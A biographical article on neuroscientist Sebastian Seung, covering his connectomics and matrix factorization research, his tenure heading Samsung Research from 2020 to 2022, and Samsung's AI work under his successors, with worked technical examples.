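# Sebastian Seung at Samsung Research and his public statements on AI

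## From brain mapping to Samsung, before June 2020

Sebastian Seung (승현준, Seung Hyun-joon) is an American neuroscientist and computer scientist at Princeton University. He helped found connectomics, the field that maps the wiring of brains neuron by neuron, mostly from electron microscope images. Samsung Electronics hired him as a research adviser in June 2018, and from June 2020 to December 2022 he headed Samsung Research, the company's research and development arm for finished products such as phones, televisions and appliances. In December 2025 the press reported that he had founded Memazing, a company that aims to build digital brains.

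### Physics, Bell Labs and MIT

Seung trained as a physicist. At 17 he was already taking graduate courses at Harvard, according to Gareth Cook's 2015 profile in the New York Times Magazine, *Sebastian Seung’s Quest to Map the Human Brain*, and he received his doctorate there in 1990. A summer internship in 1989 at Bell Labs, then AT&T's research laboratory, drew him away from physics. There, the Israeli theorist Haim Sompolinsky introduced him to the question of how a network of neurons could learn and then suddenly understand.

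He later joined Bell Labs as a researcher. In *Capsule Introduction* (2012), Yi Kwang-keun (이광근) recalled that the Korean researchers there gossiped in 1993 about a Korean American newcomer in the theoretical physics group who was reputed to be a genius. The newcomer often came to Yi's corridor, where the software researchers sat, to talk and joke with a machine-learning theorist two doors down.

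Accounts disagree about when Seung moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he had probably arrived by 1998. One date in circulation, 2004, is certainly too late, because MIT News's *Three named as new HHMI investigators* (2000) lists him as an assistant professor of computational neuroscience in May 2000, when the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, chose him for long-term support. *H Sebastian Seung*, an entry in the online academic family tree Neurotree, lists a research assistant working for him at MIT in 1998–1999, but this evidence is weaker because users supply the entries. By 2005 he was a full professor with tenure.

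### Building wholes from parts

Seung's best-known work in machine learning is nonnegative matrix factorization, which he developed with his Bell Labs colleague Daniel Lee and published in 1999. The method finds the parts that make up a set of data without anyone specifying them in advance.

Suppose the data are pictures. Put them in a table V with one column per picture and one row per pixel, so that each entry is the brightness of one pixel in one picture. The method looks for two smaller tables, W and H, whose product comes close to V. Each column of W is a part. Each column of H is a recipe, with the amount of each part that goes into one picture. No entry in either table may be negative. Here is a case with four pixels, three pictures and two parts, where the fit happens to be exact:

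```
     V              W            H

  2  0  1         1  0        2  0  1
  2  0  1    =    1  0    ×   0  1  3
  0  1  3         0  1
  0  2  6         0  2
```

The first part lights up the top two pixels equally. The second lights up the bottom two, the last twice as brightly as the other. The third column of H is (1, 3), so the third picture is the first part plus three times the second: (1, 1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1, 2) = (1, 1, 3, 6), which is the third column of V.

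The method finds the parts here because it bans negative numbers. Without the ban, one could take the first and third pictures as the "parts" and get the second by subtraction, as a third of picture three minus a sixth of picture one, even though picture three is a whole and not a part of anything. When recipes can only add, this is impossible, and the two parts shown are the only possible answer in this example, apart from their scale and order.

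The procedure for computing the tables starts with random positive numbers and repeatedly multiplies each entry by a correction factor, which depends on the ratio between V and the current product WH. The factors are never negative, so the entries cannot become negative. In *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Lee and Seung analysed two versions of this procedure. One minimizes the squared error between V and WH, and the other a generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a different measure of mismatch. They proved that neither version makes the fit worse from one step to the next. However, the procedure can still settle on a solution that small changes cannot improve, even though a better one exists.

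Lee and Seung tried the method on 2,429 small images of faces and set it to find 49 parts. It produced parts resembling noses, mouths and other features, while principal component analysis, an older technique that permits subtraction, produced ghostly whole faces. The method reduced about 877,000 pixel values to about 137,000 numbers in W and H. When they used word counts from encyclopedia articles instead of pixels, the parts were topics. The word "lead" appeared in two of them, once with metals and once with "person", "rules" and "law". Lee and Seung did not expect one layer of parts to handle objects photographed from very different angles.

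A real neural circuit might also work under something like the same rule, because neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and a connection that excites its target does not normally switch to inhibiting it. In 2008 the work won Seung the engineering award of the Ho-Am Prize, which Samsung's then chairman, Lee Kun-hee, had set up in 1990, as the Ho-Am Foundation records. Seung took a job with Samsung in 2018.

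### How a connectome gets made

By 2005 Seung had lost faith in theories like these as explanations of the brain. He could build mathematical models of neural circuits, but nobody could look inside a brain to check them. David Tank, a mentor from Bell Labs, suggested that he work on ways to look inside the brain instead. In January 2006 Seung took two students to Heidelberg to learn from Winfried Denk, who had built a machine that imaged brain tissue finely enough to show the connections between single neurons. His students had thought the idea was terrible, and some theorists found the work, in Seung's phrase, "too blue-collar". The Hughes institute withdrew its funding in 2010.

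The aim was a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In *Q&A with Sebastian Seung*, an interview with Maia Szalavitz, he compared it to the route map at the back of an airline magazine, with 100 billion cities and 10,000 flights out of each. To make one, researchers first slice the tissue. Sydney Brenner's group, which began the first complete connectome in 1970, cut a worm one millimetre long into thousands of sections, each a thousandth of the width of a human hair. An electron microscope then photographs every section, because the thinnest branches of neurons are too fine for ordinary light microscopes. Some newer machines combine the two steps by imaging the surface of a block of tissue, stripping off a very thin layer with a beam of ions, and imaging the surface beneath. A change in room temperature of a fraction of a degree can spoil the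 sample. At the Janelia Research Campus near Washington, one such run had lasted months and was within days of finishing when the air conditioning faltered in a heat wave, and the team lost everything.

The stacked images do not quite line up, because sections shift, stretch and tear. Alignment software finds the same features in neighbouring images and warps the images until those features line up. If the alignment is wrong, a neuron seems to jump sideways from one image to the next, and whoever traces it may continue into the wrong cell.

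The next step is tracing, which means following each neuron through the whole stack and noting where it contacts others. Brenner's team traced the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* with pens. The worm has only 302 neurons, but the tracing took more than a dozen years, and the map came out in 1986. When Seung started, he estimated that one person would need about a million years to trace a cubic millimetre of human cortex.

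So his group used neural networks for the job. According to Princeton Engineering, Seung and his students began in the 2000s to apply convolutional networks, which pass the same small learned filters over every region of an image. People first colour in some neurons by hand, and the network learns from these examples to estimate where one cell stops and the next begins. Software uses the estimates to join neighbouring points into three-dimensional pieces of neuron. After Seung moved to Princeton in 2014, his laboratory applied the method to much larger sets of images.

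People have to correct the output because neurons have long, thin branches. A branch can be as thin as a ten-thousandth of a millimetre and run from one side of the head to the other. A program can be right almost everywhere and still produce a badly wrong map, because one false break in a branch cuts off everything beyond it, and one false join fuses two cells.

In 2012 Seung's laboratory launched EyeWire, an online game in which players make these corrections. A player gets a small cube of tissue from a mouse's retina, with part of a neuron already coloured in by the software, then scrolls through it and earns points for colouring in the stretches that the software missed. Seung explained why he needed the players in Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome*, an interview from the time of his 2012 book: "Our AI is not accurate enough to map the connectome by itself." By January 2015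 the game had drawn 165,000 players, and the Simons Foundation later put the number above 300,000. In 2014 Seung and his colleagues published a study in *Nature* of how neurons in the retina detect the direction of movement, using wiring that players and software had traced together.

He saw the arrangement as temporary. In 2015 he still hoped AI would one day do the whole job. In the meantime, he wanted a company to give EyeWire characters and a plot so that people would play it purely for fun.

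### The book "Connectome" and mind uploading

Seung's book *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are* (2012) argues that a person's identity lies in their connectome, the connections between their neurons. Both genes and experience shape those connections. Seung distinguishes between a self made of thoughts and feelings that change from moment to moment and a stable self that holds memories, skills and character. He compares the first to the water in a river and the second, the connectome, to the riverbed, which guides the water and which the water slowly reshapes. The connectome changes in four ways, which he calls the four R's: existing connections grow stronger or weaker (reweighting), new ones form and old ones vanish (reconnection), neurons grow and lose branches (rewiring), and neurons themselves appear and die (regeneration).

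He pointed to Anna Bagenholm to show that the stable self could survive without the stream. Bagenholm, a young doctor, fell through ice in Norway in 1999 and spent more than an hour in the water. Her heart stopped and her body temperature fell to 57 degrees Fahrenheit (about 14 Celsius). She recovered, went back to work and skied again. Her recovery is good evidence that memories do not depend on continuous brain activity, but weaker evidence that they are stored specifically in the wiring, since cold also preserves the chemistry inside cells.

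Seung treated the thesis as a hypothesis, and he told Scientific American which two tests excited him most. One was to see a memory. If learning changes the connections between neurons, a good enough map should show the change. His book proposed trying to read a bird's song from a map of HVC, a region of the songbird brain that may store the song in its wiring. By 2015 he was setting up experiments with Tank and the Nobel laureate Richard Axel to look for memories in the connectomes of mice. The other test concerned "connectopathies", his word for hypothetical miswirings behind disorders such as autism and schizophrenia. In *Connectome*, a talk on the book, Seung said the goal was to compare the connectomes of normal and disordered brains.

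The last chapters discuss freezing the dead and mind uploading, the idea of running a person's mind as a computer simulation. If you are your connectome, a good enough simulation of it would seem to be you. Seung discussed testing this by whether friends could tell the difference and whether the upload felt like its old self from the inside. He was much more doubtful that anyone could build such a thing. He told Scientific American that a whole human connectome might take about 40 years, assuming computing power was the only real limit, and that he did not know whether simulating the brain afterwards would be possible. Having the genome had not given anyone a simulation of a cell, he said, though he allowed that a connectome might bring one closer to a simulated brain. Seung, who later founded Memazing, also said that people who worked on brain simulation were in many ways "out of touch with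 science" and too taken with science fiction.

The main objection from other neuroscientists was that wiring alone is not enough to explain how a brain works. Eve Marder of Brandeis University told the New York Times Magazine that the connectome was "absolutely necessary and completely insufficient". She studies the neurons that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, circuits of about 30 cells. She has shown that neuromodulators, chemicals that wash over a whole region of the nervous system, can fundamentally change what such a circuit does without changing its wiring. A connectome does not include these chemicals. By 2015 the worm's connectome had been complete for almost three decades, but biologists still could not say how the animal remembers, partly because they had so few recordings of its neurons at work to compare with the map.

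Seung agreed with her. "Necessary," he answered, "is still a pretty strong word, right?" This seems a sound defence of making maps, and even the worm's map remained a standard reference, though it left much unexplained. But Seung's answer meant giving up a good deal of the book's slogan. If the same wiring can behave differently depending on its chemistry, the wiring alone does not determine how a brain will act, and anyone who wants to rebuild a mind needs more than the map.

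### Samsung hires Seung and Lee

On 4 June 2018 Samsung (2018) announced that it was hiring Seung and his old co-author Lee. Lee came from the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked on robots and machine learning. Both men joined Samsung Research, which the company had reorganized the year before as the advanced research hub of its finished-products business, then called the SET Business. Seung did not join the Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology (SAIT), another well-known Samsung laboratory, which does longer-range research under its own head.

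The hiring was part of a rapid expansion. Samsung Research had recently set up AI centres in South Korea, the United States, Britain, Canada and Russia. VentureBeat reported a plan to employ more than 1,000 researchers by 2020. H. S. Kim, then head of Samsung Research, had promised in January that every Samsung product would have features based on machine learning by 2020.

Samsung wanted the two professors for "fundamental research on AI" that might also transform its business. Its list of Seung's achievements included the factorization work with Lee, an early walking robot that learned by trial and error, and the use of convolutional networks to divide images into their parts, the technique behind his brain maps. In a two-sentence statement for the announcement, Seung called Samsung "committed to tapping the full potential of artificial intelligence" and looked forward to helping "discover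 what lies ahead in AI". He did not mention dangers, but people rarely do in hiring announcements, so the omission doesn't show what he thought about AI risk.

His title was chief research scientist. VentureBeat wrote that he and Lee would oversee machine learning projects, which suggests a manager's job, but later reporting describes a role closer to an adviser's. Kim wrote in the Asia Business Daily in June 2020, in *Samsung Electronics Appoints AI Expert Sebastian Seung as Head of 'Samsung Research'*, that Seung advised on AI strategy and advanced research, and so helped the company establish its AI centres abroad and recruit for them. He cannot have started the whole network, since Samsung had announced centres in all five countries before it announced his appointment. A professor with his contacts would have been most useful in recruitment.

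He kept his post at Princeton. Samsung introduced him as the university's Evnin Professor, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that he advised, listed both Princeton and Samsung as his institutions. Kim still called him a Princeton professor in June 2020, when Samsung promoted him from adviser to head of Samsung Research. Fuller-Wright (2026) identified him by the same Princeton chair in *Sebastian Seung elected to the National Academy of Sciences*.

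## Head of Samsung Research, June 2020 to December 2022

On 24 June 2020 Samsung Electronics announced that Seung, then 54, would become president and head of Samsung Research. The job covered 15 research and development centres and 7 AI centres in 13 countries, according to Kim and Business Insider India. Samsung expected him to use his academic contacts to recruit researchers and to work more closely with outside laboratories.

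The appointment also helped Lee Jae-yong, the company's vice chairman and de facto leader, keep a promise. In May he had told a national press conference that Samsung would recruit talented people from outside, whatever their gender, academic background or nationality. Kim counted Seung as the first such recruit, although Seung had already advised the company for two years.

Samsung named AI, 5G and automotive chips as growth businesses in 2018, two years before Seung became head of Samsung Research. Kim writes in *Yesterday 'Field', Today 'Talent'... Lee Jae-yong Accelerates 'New Samsung'* that Lee personally oversaw both the AI strategy and the hiring for it. In November 2019, Lee and Seung met Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to discuss that strategy. Kim also reports that Seung took the new job because he agreed with Lee that Samsung had to develop AI faster, but gives no source,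 and the explanation sounds like the company's version. SamMobile, a news site that covers Samsung, thought the appointment put AI at the centre of the company's long-term research but expected no immediate change in everyday work.

It is hard to say which priorities Seung chose. His speeches are good evidence of what Samsung Research was working on, but much weaker evidence of who decided on it.

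### The 2020 AI Forum

Samsung holds an AI Forum every autumn, with SAIT running the first day and Samsung Research the second. In his keynote on 3 November 2020, Seung listed the areas in which Samsung was speeding up its research: vision and graphics, speech and language, robotics, health and wellness, and on-device AI, which runs on the phone or appliance itself instead of on a remote server. Samsung could use nearly all of these in its phones, televisions and appliances, so the list doesn't show which areas had priority.

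Seung said that academic researchers had more freedom, but that the constraints on corporate research were "the driving force that enables creative problem-solving". Dongwoo Lee (2020), in *Samsung Electronics "Making Life Richer and More Convenient"... Human-Centered AI Research*, also reported Seung's closing hope that people would think harder about how AI could change behaviour in ways that improve lives. Lee's report includes no comment from him on the concern that a company's AI might change its customers' behaviour for the company's benefit.

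Afterwards Seung moderated a panel. According to Samsung (2020), he began by asking about the risk of data manipulation as AI develops, which Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University had raised in his talk. Kambhampati answered that researchers had to stay vigilant and address the problem of AI systems that manipulate data inadvertently. Seung then passed on a viewer's question about whether companies and academics needed new ways of handling data. Devi Parikh of the Georgia Institute of Technology replied that academics often lacked data, while companies had plenty but faced more restrictions on using it. She wanted methods that work with little data, and more cooperation between companies and academics.

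The last question was whether AI would equal human intelligence within 70 years, about as long as the field had existed. Daniel Lee, Seung's old co-author and by then head of Samsung's AI centre in New York, was "optimistic" but saw many hard problems in the way. Christopher Manning of Stanford said that AI was reaching the limits of what large amounts of data could solve by themselves, and that researchers should build systems for ordinary people as well as for huge corporations. Samsung's account includes no answer from Seung. It was Yann LeCun of New York University, not Seung, who said on SAIT's panel the day before that AI lacked major pieces even for animal-level intelligence.

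Moderators usually ask questions rather than answer them, so Seung's silence on the 70 years is weak evidence of his views. He may have opened with a question about manipulation because he thought the subject worth discussing, or only because Kambhampati's talk had raised it. In the published accounts of his speeches as head of Samsung Research, Seung himself did not warn of any danger from AI.

### A robot that Samsung showed and one that it sold

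In January 2021 Seung was Samsung's public face at CES, the large consumer electronics show, held online that year. In a signed editorial, *Samsung Envisions a Better Normal in 2021*, Seung (2021) told readers to imagine "a trusted partner around the house" that could set the table or put the groceries away. The editorial mostly promoted Samsung's press conference on 11 January. Samsung presented a refrigerator with changeable panels and a 110-inch television there alongside its robots, so Seung was plainly speaking for the whole consumer business, not just his laboratories.

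The partner was Bot Handy, a one-armed robot. Tom's Guide's *Samsung's new Bot Handy robot is a bit creepy* (2021) described its three joints and clamp-like hand, and quoted Seung calling the robot "an extension of you" in the kitchen and living room. It had cameras on its head and arm and could stretch to reach higher places. Samsung said it could load a dishwasher, pick up laundry and pour wine.

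Picking up a glass is harder than it sounds, because the robot has to squeeze neither too little nor too much. A clamp with two pads holds an object by friction. Each pad must press with a force of at least

W / 2μ

where W is the object's weight and μ measures how well the pad grips the surface. Suppose a glass weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams). If μ is 0.5, each pad has to press with 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ drops to 0.1, each has to press with 15 newtons, which might crush a paper cup of the same weight. Cameras cannot measure weight, grip or strength directly, so a robot that relies on them has to guess from what the object looks like.

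Samsung (2021) claimed that Bot Handy could tell materials apart and choose the force to match, but did not explain how. In a footnote, Samsung added that Bot Handy was not for sale and that it had demonstrated the robot's abilities "in test settings". Engadget's *Samsung's latest home robots can do chores* noted that the company would not say when, or whether, anyone could buy one, and Robotics 24/7's *Top 10 Robots of Digital CES 2021* (2021) called it "only a concept", similar to early collaborative robots in factories.

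Samsung appears never to have sold Bot Handy. In December 2021 the company replaced a task force on commercializing robots with a permanent team, and Asia Economy's *Samsung's 'Robot Business Team' Officially Launched* carried a photograph of Seung taking a cup of water from Bot Handy. But Asia Economy's *Samsung's Han Jong-hee* reported that Han, one of Samsung's chief executives, named a different robot, the EX1, as the one the company was preparing to release in 2023. In July 2026 Samsung set up another robotics division, and The Investor still described the company as moving "to turn robots into a commercial business". Ballie, a rolling robot that Samsung had unveiled a year before Bot Handy, never went on sale either. Android Authority blamed problems common to home robots, which have to reliably do more than a phone or a smart speaker already does.

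Seung was not solely responsible for these robots. Samsung had shown Bot Care, a companion robot, as early as 2019 and Ballie in 2020, before he took over. He presented Bot Care again in 2021. He may have shaped Bot Handy more, but he had been in charge for less than seven months when he introduced it.

The robot vacuum cleaner from the same press conference did go on sale. Samsung launched it in South Korea on 27 April 2021 (Kim, *Samsung Launches 'Bespoke Jet Bot AI' Robot Vacuum Cleaner*). Samsung (2021) announced a June launch in the United States and Europe under the name Jet Bot AI+.

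The vacuum first has to work out where it is. Its LiDAR sensor sends out laser light and uses the reflections to measure the distance to whatever the light hits. The robot builds a map by scanning the room repeatedly, and finds its position by comparing a new scan with the map. The sensor supplies its own light, so it doesn't need a lit room.

A map of walls and furniture won't show a cable on the floor, though. For that the vacuum has a stereo depth camera, which looks at the same point from two places. The nearer the point, the more it shifts between the two views:

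distance = focal length × gap between the views / shift

With a gap of 5 centimetres and a focal length of 600 pixels, for example, a shift of 30 pixels means the point is 600 × 5 / 30 = 100 centimetres away. A shift of 60 pixels puts it at 50 centimetres. Samsung called its sensor "active", which normally means it also projects a pattern of light, so that even a blank surface has something to match. According to Samsung figures reported by YugaTech, the camera was equivalent to 256,000 distance sensors and could detect objects as small as one centimetre.

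The last step is to identify the object, which determines how close the vacuum goes. Samsung had trained the recognition software on more than a million images. According to ChannelDrive's *Samsung Elevates Bar for Smart Robot Vacuums with the Jet Bot AI+*, the vacuum would clean close around toys, keep a safe distance from porcelain vases, and avoid excrement, glass cups and electrical cables altogether.

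The robot vacuum was a real AI product, and Samsung sold it while Seung was head of Samsung Research, but it is less clear how much his organization contributed. Part of the recognition system came from Intel. In *Samsung Electronics Accelerates Entry into Overseas Robot Vacuum Market*, Kim credited Intel's Movidius technology with a role in both object recognition and driving. Seung had been head for only ten months when the vacuum went on sale in Korea, so much of the development probably happened before he took over.

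### Phone cameras and 6G

Seung spoke about the vacuums again at the AI Forum on 2 November 2021. His other examples were phone cameras that gave people new ways to be creative, and on-device AI for managing televisions and air conditioners. Neither Samsung's report nor the Korean press report of the speech mentions Bot Handy.

The two reports differ on what he said. In Samsung's English version (2021), he said that AI "was thought impossible, but is now becoming a reality". In Kim Heung-soon (2021), *AI Technology Will Enhance Human Life... Applied Across All R&D Fields*, he calls AI a technology that drives innovation in every field and does not mention impossibility. Both report him saying that AI had reached every research area at Samsung Research. The English version contains his boldest reported claim about AI's abilities while in this job, but the claim is too vague to test because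 he did not say what people had thought impossible or what would become possible next.

His responsibilities went well beyond AI. In May 2022 Samsung held its first forum on 6G, the mobile networks that will follow 5G. Seung said it was "the right time to start preparing" and that the work would take many years. In Samsung's report (2022), the statements about AI came from other people. Jeffrey Andrews of the University of Texas at Austin called deep learning a key technology for 6G, and Charlie Zhang of Samsung Research America expected engineers to make AI a native part of the network's protocols.

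Shi Jin of Southeast University in China gave the example of a base station with many antennas, which can aim its signal at a phone but first needs information about how walls and distance distort that signal. The phone measures the distortion and reports it back, which uses capacity that could carry data. With deep learning, one neural network on the phone can learn to compress the report, and another at the base station can learn to reconstruct it.

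### Learning like a brain

Seung's interests and the company's marketing were visibly different at his last AI Forum as head, in November 2022. Samsung Research gave its day the theme "Scaling AI for the Real World" and promoted hyperscale AI, meaning very large models trained on very large amounts of data. Samsung (2022), not Seung, said that such a model "can evolve to the human level of thinking", in an introduction to an explainer by Joohyung Lee, a vice president at Samsung Research.

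The programme in Samsung Research's *Samsung AI Forum 2022* (2022) lists Seung's subject as an "Evolutionary approach to brain-inspired learning algorithms". In a preview, *6th 'Samsung AI Forum' Held… Han Jonghee "AI Will Lead Cam Tech"*, Park (2022) wrote that Seung would propose a new algorithm, based on brain science, for unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels).

A paper from earlier that year suggests what he had in mind, though the talk may have covered something else. In *Kernel similarity matching with Hebbian neural networks* (2022), Seung and his co-author Kyle Luther reasoned that the brain learns so well that "there must be insights to be gained" from making algorithms more like it. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates an error at the output and sends corrections back through every layer. It is doubtful that real neurons can do this.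 A Hebbian rule instead changes each connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, so the connection needs no information from elsewhere in the network.

Luther and Seung wanted a network with such rules to respond in similar ways to similar inputs. In outline, it should make this sum small over all pairs of inputs i and j:

Σ (k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − yᵢ · yⱼ)²

Here x is an input, y is the network's response (a list of numbers), and k, the kernel, is a formula that scores how alike two inputs are. The dot product yᵢ · yⱼ scores how alike the two responses are. The network doesn't need labels for the inputs. If pictures A and B score 0.9 with each other, C scores 0.1 with both, and every picture scores 1 with itself, then the responses to A and B should be arrows of length 1 about 26 degrees apart. The response to C should also have length 1 and point about 84 degrees away from each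 of them.

Other researchers had already done this with Hebbian rules for a simple, linear kind of similarity. Bahroun and colleagues had handled more complicated kinds by first passing the inputs through random nonlinear features. Luther and Seung's network learned the features instead.

Of the views on AI that Seung expressed in these years, this one is the most likely to be his own. In April 2019, at the launch of Samsung's plan for system semiconductors, he had already said that "brain structures must be integrated into AI technology". The view also fits his work in connectomics. In *Petascale connectomics and beyond*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, he expected the new maps of brain wiring to constrain theories of how brains learn. Samsung had no commercial need for him to express this view, since it did not present its vacuum or Bot Handy as brain-inspired.

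Three weeks after the forum, OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose abilities came from backpropagation and an enormous amount of text. This made the brain look less necessary as a guide to building AI, though it didn't refute Seung, who had not said that large models would fail.

### The 1,271 patents

In *New Samsung Strengthens Synergy of '6G·AI'... Leading Communications and Driving AI* (December 2022), Moon wrote that Samsung set a world record by filing 1,271 AI patents from January 2020 to June 2021, "while President Seung was head of Samsung Research", ahead of Intel and IBM.

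Seung became head of Samsung Research on 24 June 2020, so almost six of the 18 months came before he started. If Samsung filed at a steady rate, about 860 of the 1,271 applications were filed after he started, and many of those must describe work that began earlier.

The number also covers the wrong organization. It matches a count in Verdict, a business news site that used a database from the analytics company GlobalData. GlobalData used keywords to help tag patents as AI and assigned them to companies, so the 1,271 patents belong to Samsung Electronics as a whole, including its chip business. Intel had 505 and IBM 461. Verdict compared large technology companies over a year and a half, which doesn't establish a world record, and it named IBM and Microsoft as the overall leaders after adding jobs, deals and company filings.

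Samsung was filing many AI patents long before Seung became head of Samsung Research. The research firm IPlytics ranked it third in the world in January 2019, according to The Investor. ITPro's *Europe lags behind on AI patents as Samsung dominates* ranked it first for the decade to 2020. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, counts the company's patents over a longer period in its profile *Samsung*.

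| Count | Period | Samsung's AI patents | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPlytics, in The Investor | up to January 2019 | 11,243 | 3rd |
| ITPro | 2010–2020 | 5,073 | 1st |
| GlobalData, in Verdict | January 2020 – June 2021 | 1,271 | 1st |
| ETO | 2015–2025 | 8,193 | 4th |

These totals cannot all measure the same thing. Even GlobalData's own numbers are hard to reconcile. Its figure of 1,271 AI filings in 18 months works out to about 850 a year, but TechHerald, reporting on GlobalData's ranking for 2020, gave Samsung "over 150" for the whole year. The rankings all show that Samsung files many AI patents, but they provide no evidence that Seung was the cause.

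### How good was the research?

Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, as SamMobile (2023) pointed out when South Korea's patent office also ranked Samsung first. The site wrote that nobody would have guessed the ranking from the poor performance of Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. The complaint is fair, since Samsung's head of research had listed speech and language among his main areas, though Bixby also predated his appointment.

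Publications give a better picture. ETO counted 3,125 AI articles by Samsung researchers between 2015 and 2025, the ninth-highest total among the companies it tracks. Samsung ranked 13th for articles at the top AI conferences, with 455, and 15th for highly cited articles, with 274. It ranked only 138th for average citations per article, but that looks worse than it is, because a small company with a couple of famous papers can easily outrank a large one that publishes thousands. By these measures, Samsung had a large and respectable research operation, somewhat behind the leaders.

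ETO's trend figures run from 2020 to 2023, close to Seung's years in charge, but they too cover the whole company. Samsung's public AI research shrank by 3.5%. Articles on computer vision fell by about 8% and on language processing by about 13%, while those on robotics grew by 16% and on large language models by 17%. Articles on AI safety grew fastest, by 21%, from a small base. The growth in robotics and large models fits the themes of Seung's forums. The overall fall is not necessarily a bad sign, since a company can do more research while publishing less. Samsung was not short of research money. Moon reported that Samsung Electronics spent a record 18.5 trillion won on research and development in the first three quarters of 2022, 14% more than a year earlier.

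His recruiting, which was a large part of why Samsung wanted him, is harder to judge. ETO estimated that the company had about 659 AI workers, 75th among the companies it tracks, but warned that its workforce data for companies outside the United States may be unreliable. Samsung seems to have been satisfied with his recruiting, because it kept him on to find researchers abroad when it replaced him as head in December 2022.

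## Samsung Research under Seung's successors, December 2022 to December 2026

In December 2022 Samsung gave Seung's job to Jeon Kyung-hoon, a mobile communications engineer whose name Samsung writes in English as Paul (Kyungwhoon) Cheun. Cheun had been a professor at the Pohang University of Science and Technology before he ran Samsung's network business, and Moon credits him with leading the world's first commercial launch of 5G. He also became chief technology officer of the DX Division, which put him in charge of all its research and development. Seung kept the rank of president and took over global research cooperation.

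### Why Samsung moved Seung

Samsung explained the change only in general terms, saying that Cheun would "lead the discovery of future growth engines" and that Seung would strengthen ties with foreign universities and research institutes and recruit leading researchers. The company did not criticize Seung's work.

According to Moon, industry insiders thought Samsung wanted its 6G and AI research to support each other. Others saw Cheun's double appointment as a way to strengthen the mobile business, which people had regarded as one of Samsung's growth engines since Lee Jae-yong's pardon and return to work in August 2022. The appliance business had faced criticism over the quality of its washing machines, and Samsung had poor results and growing unsold inventory. Both readings are plausible, but their sources are unnamed.

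It is unclear whether the change was a demotion. Seung lost control of the laboratories, which is a large loss for a research executive, but his new job closely resembled the advisory work that had earned him the promotion in 2020. There is little evidence of Samsung's reasons, though it seems to have wanted a manager from one of its own businesses to run research and a well-connected professor to find people.

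Moon writes that Seung had led Samsung Research for three years, but Seung had held the job for only about two and a half years, since June 2020. The English translation of Moon's article also misidentifies Seung as "Seunghyun Jun" in a photo caption.

Moon expected him to lead AI research cooperation in person, mainly in North America, where Samsung had AI centres in Silicon Valley, New York, Toronto and Montreal. The new job would not involve acquisitions or sales. His next venture to make the news was Memazing, in December 2025.

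### Gauss and AI on the phone

Cheun took over less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and generative AI dominated his three years. Samsung presented three generative models of its own, called Gauss, at its AI Forum in November 2023. The language model could write emails, summarize documents and translate, the code model helped programmers, and the image model generated and edited images. Samsung used them first for its employees' work. It had good reason to want an in-house system, because earlier that year it had restricted ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted internal source code into one. A second generation followed in November 2024 in three sizes, the smallest designed for devices with limited computing power.

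The Galaxy AI features, which Samsung introduced with the Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024, were more visible to customers. The phones could translate both sides of a call without sending the conversation to a server. Google supplied the Circle to Search feature, which looks up whatever the user circles on the screen, and some of the large models that Galaxy AI ran on servers.

It is difficult to fit a language model onto a phone because the phone has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in memory:

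memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 6 gigabytes of memory. That would take up most of the memory on a phone with 8 gigabytes, which also has to run other software. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces the model to 1.5 gigabytes but makes it somewhat less accurate.

Another approach is to train a smaller model in the first place. At the AI Forum in September 2025, Samsung Research presented work based on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". Suppose a training text reads "She drank from the cup". Ordinary training judges the student only by the probability it gives to "cup". The teacher offers more information, because it gives a probability to every word: say 0.6 to "cup", 0.3 to "mug" and 0.1 to "car". In the standard method, the student tries to make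 this sum small:

−Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and q(w) is the student's. Two students might both give "cup" 0.6, while the first gives "mug" 0.3 and "car" 0.1 and the second gives "mug" 0.1 and "car" 0.3. In ordinary training both have the same loss, −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With distillation the first has a loss of 0.90 and the second 1.12, so the second student learns from this one sentence that "mug" is a more likely word here than "car".

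The 2025 forum gives the best picture of Samsung Research's work near the end of Cheun's time. The theme of Samsung Research's day was "Generative to Agentic AI", with agentic AI meaning systems that make decisions and carry out tasks on their own. According to Samsung, Cheun said the company would keep developing AI "technologies that provide users with tangible benefits". His researchers presented automatic colour correction for cameras, dubbing in the original speaker's voice, teams of AI agents that analyse and write reports, and tools for running language models on phones and televisions. In a later notice for software developers, Samsung (2025) described the emphasis as on-device AI and agents that make people more productive at work.

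Much of this continued work from Seung's time. His forum speeches had already covered on-device AI and phone cameras, as Kim reported. Translation work was also under way by the 2022 forum, where SangHa Kim of Samsung Research spoke about machine translation for Samsung products and the website used the laboratory's own translation service. Another speaker that day proposed using very large AI models to give a "digital human" intelligence to match its appearance. So Samsung Research was already working with large models before ChatGPT and before Cheun, and Gauss probably drew on some of that work. The Gauss models themselves and the turn towards agents came under Cheun.

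Seung's successors seem not to have pursued his interest in learning from the brain. Samsung's list of seven research topics for the 2025 forum includes nothing on brain-inspired learning or robots, although a single online programme is weak evidence that research on either had stopped.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, Samsung Electronics was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted. Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and to publish its safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

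This was a smaller promise for Samsung than for OpenAI or Google, because the commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model small enough to translate calls on a phone falls well outside that definition, and Gauss probably did too. The promise would matter much more if Samsung tried to build a model that could compete with the leading ones.

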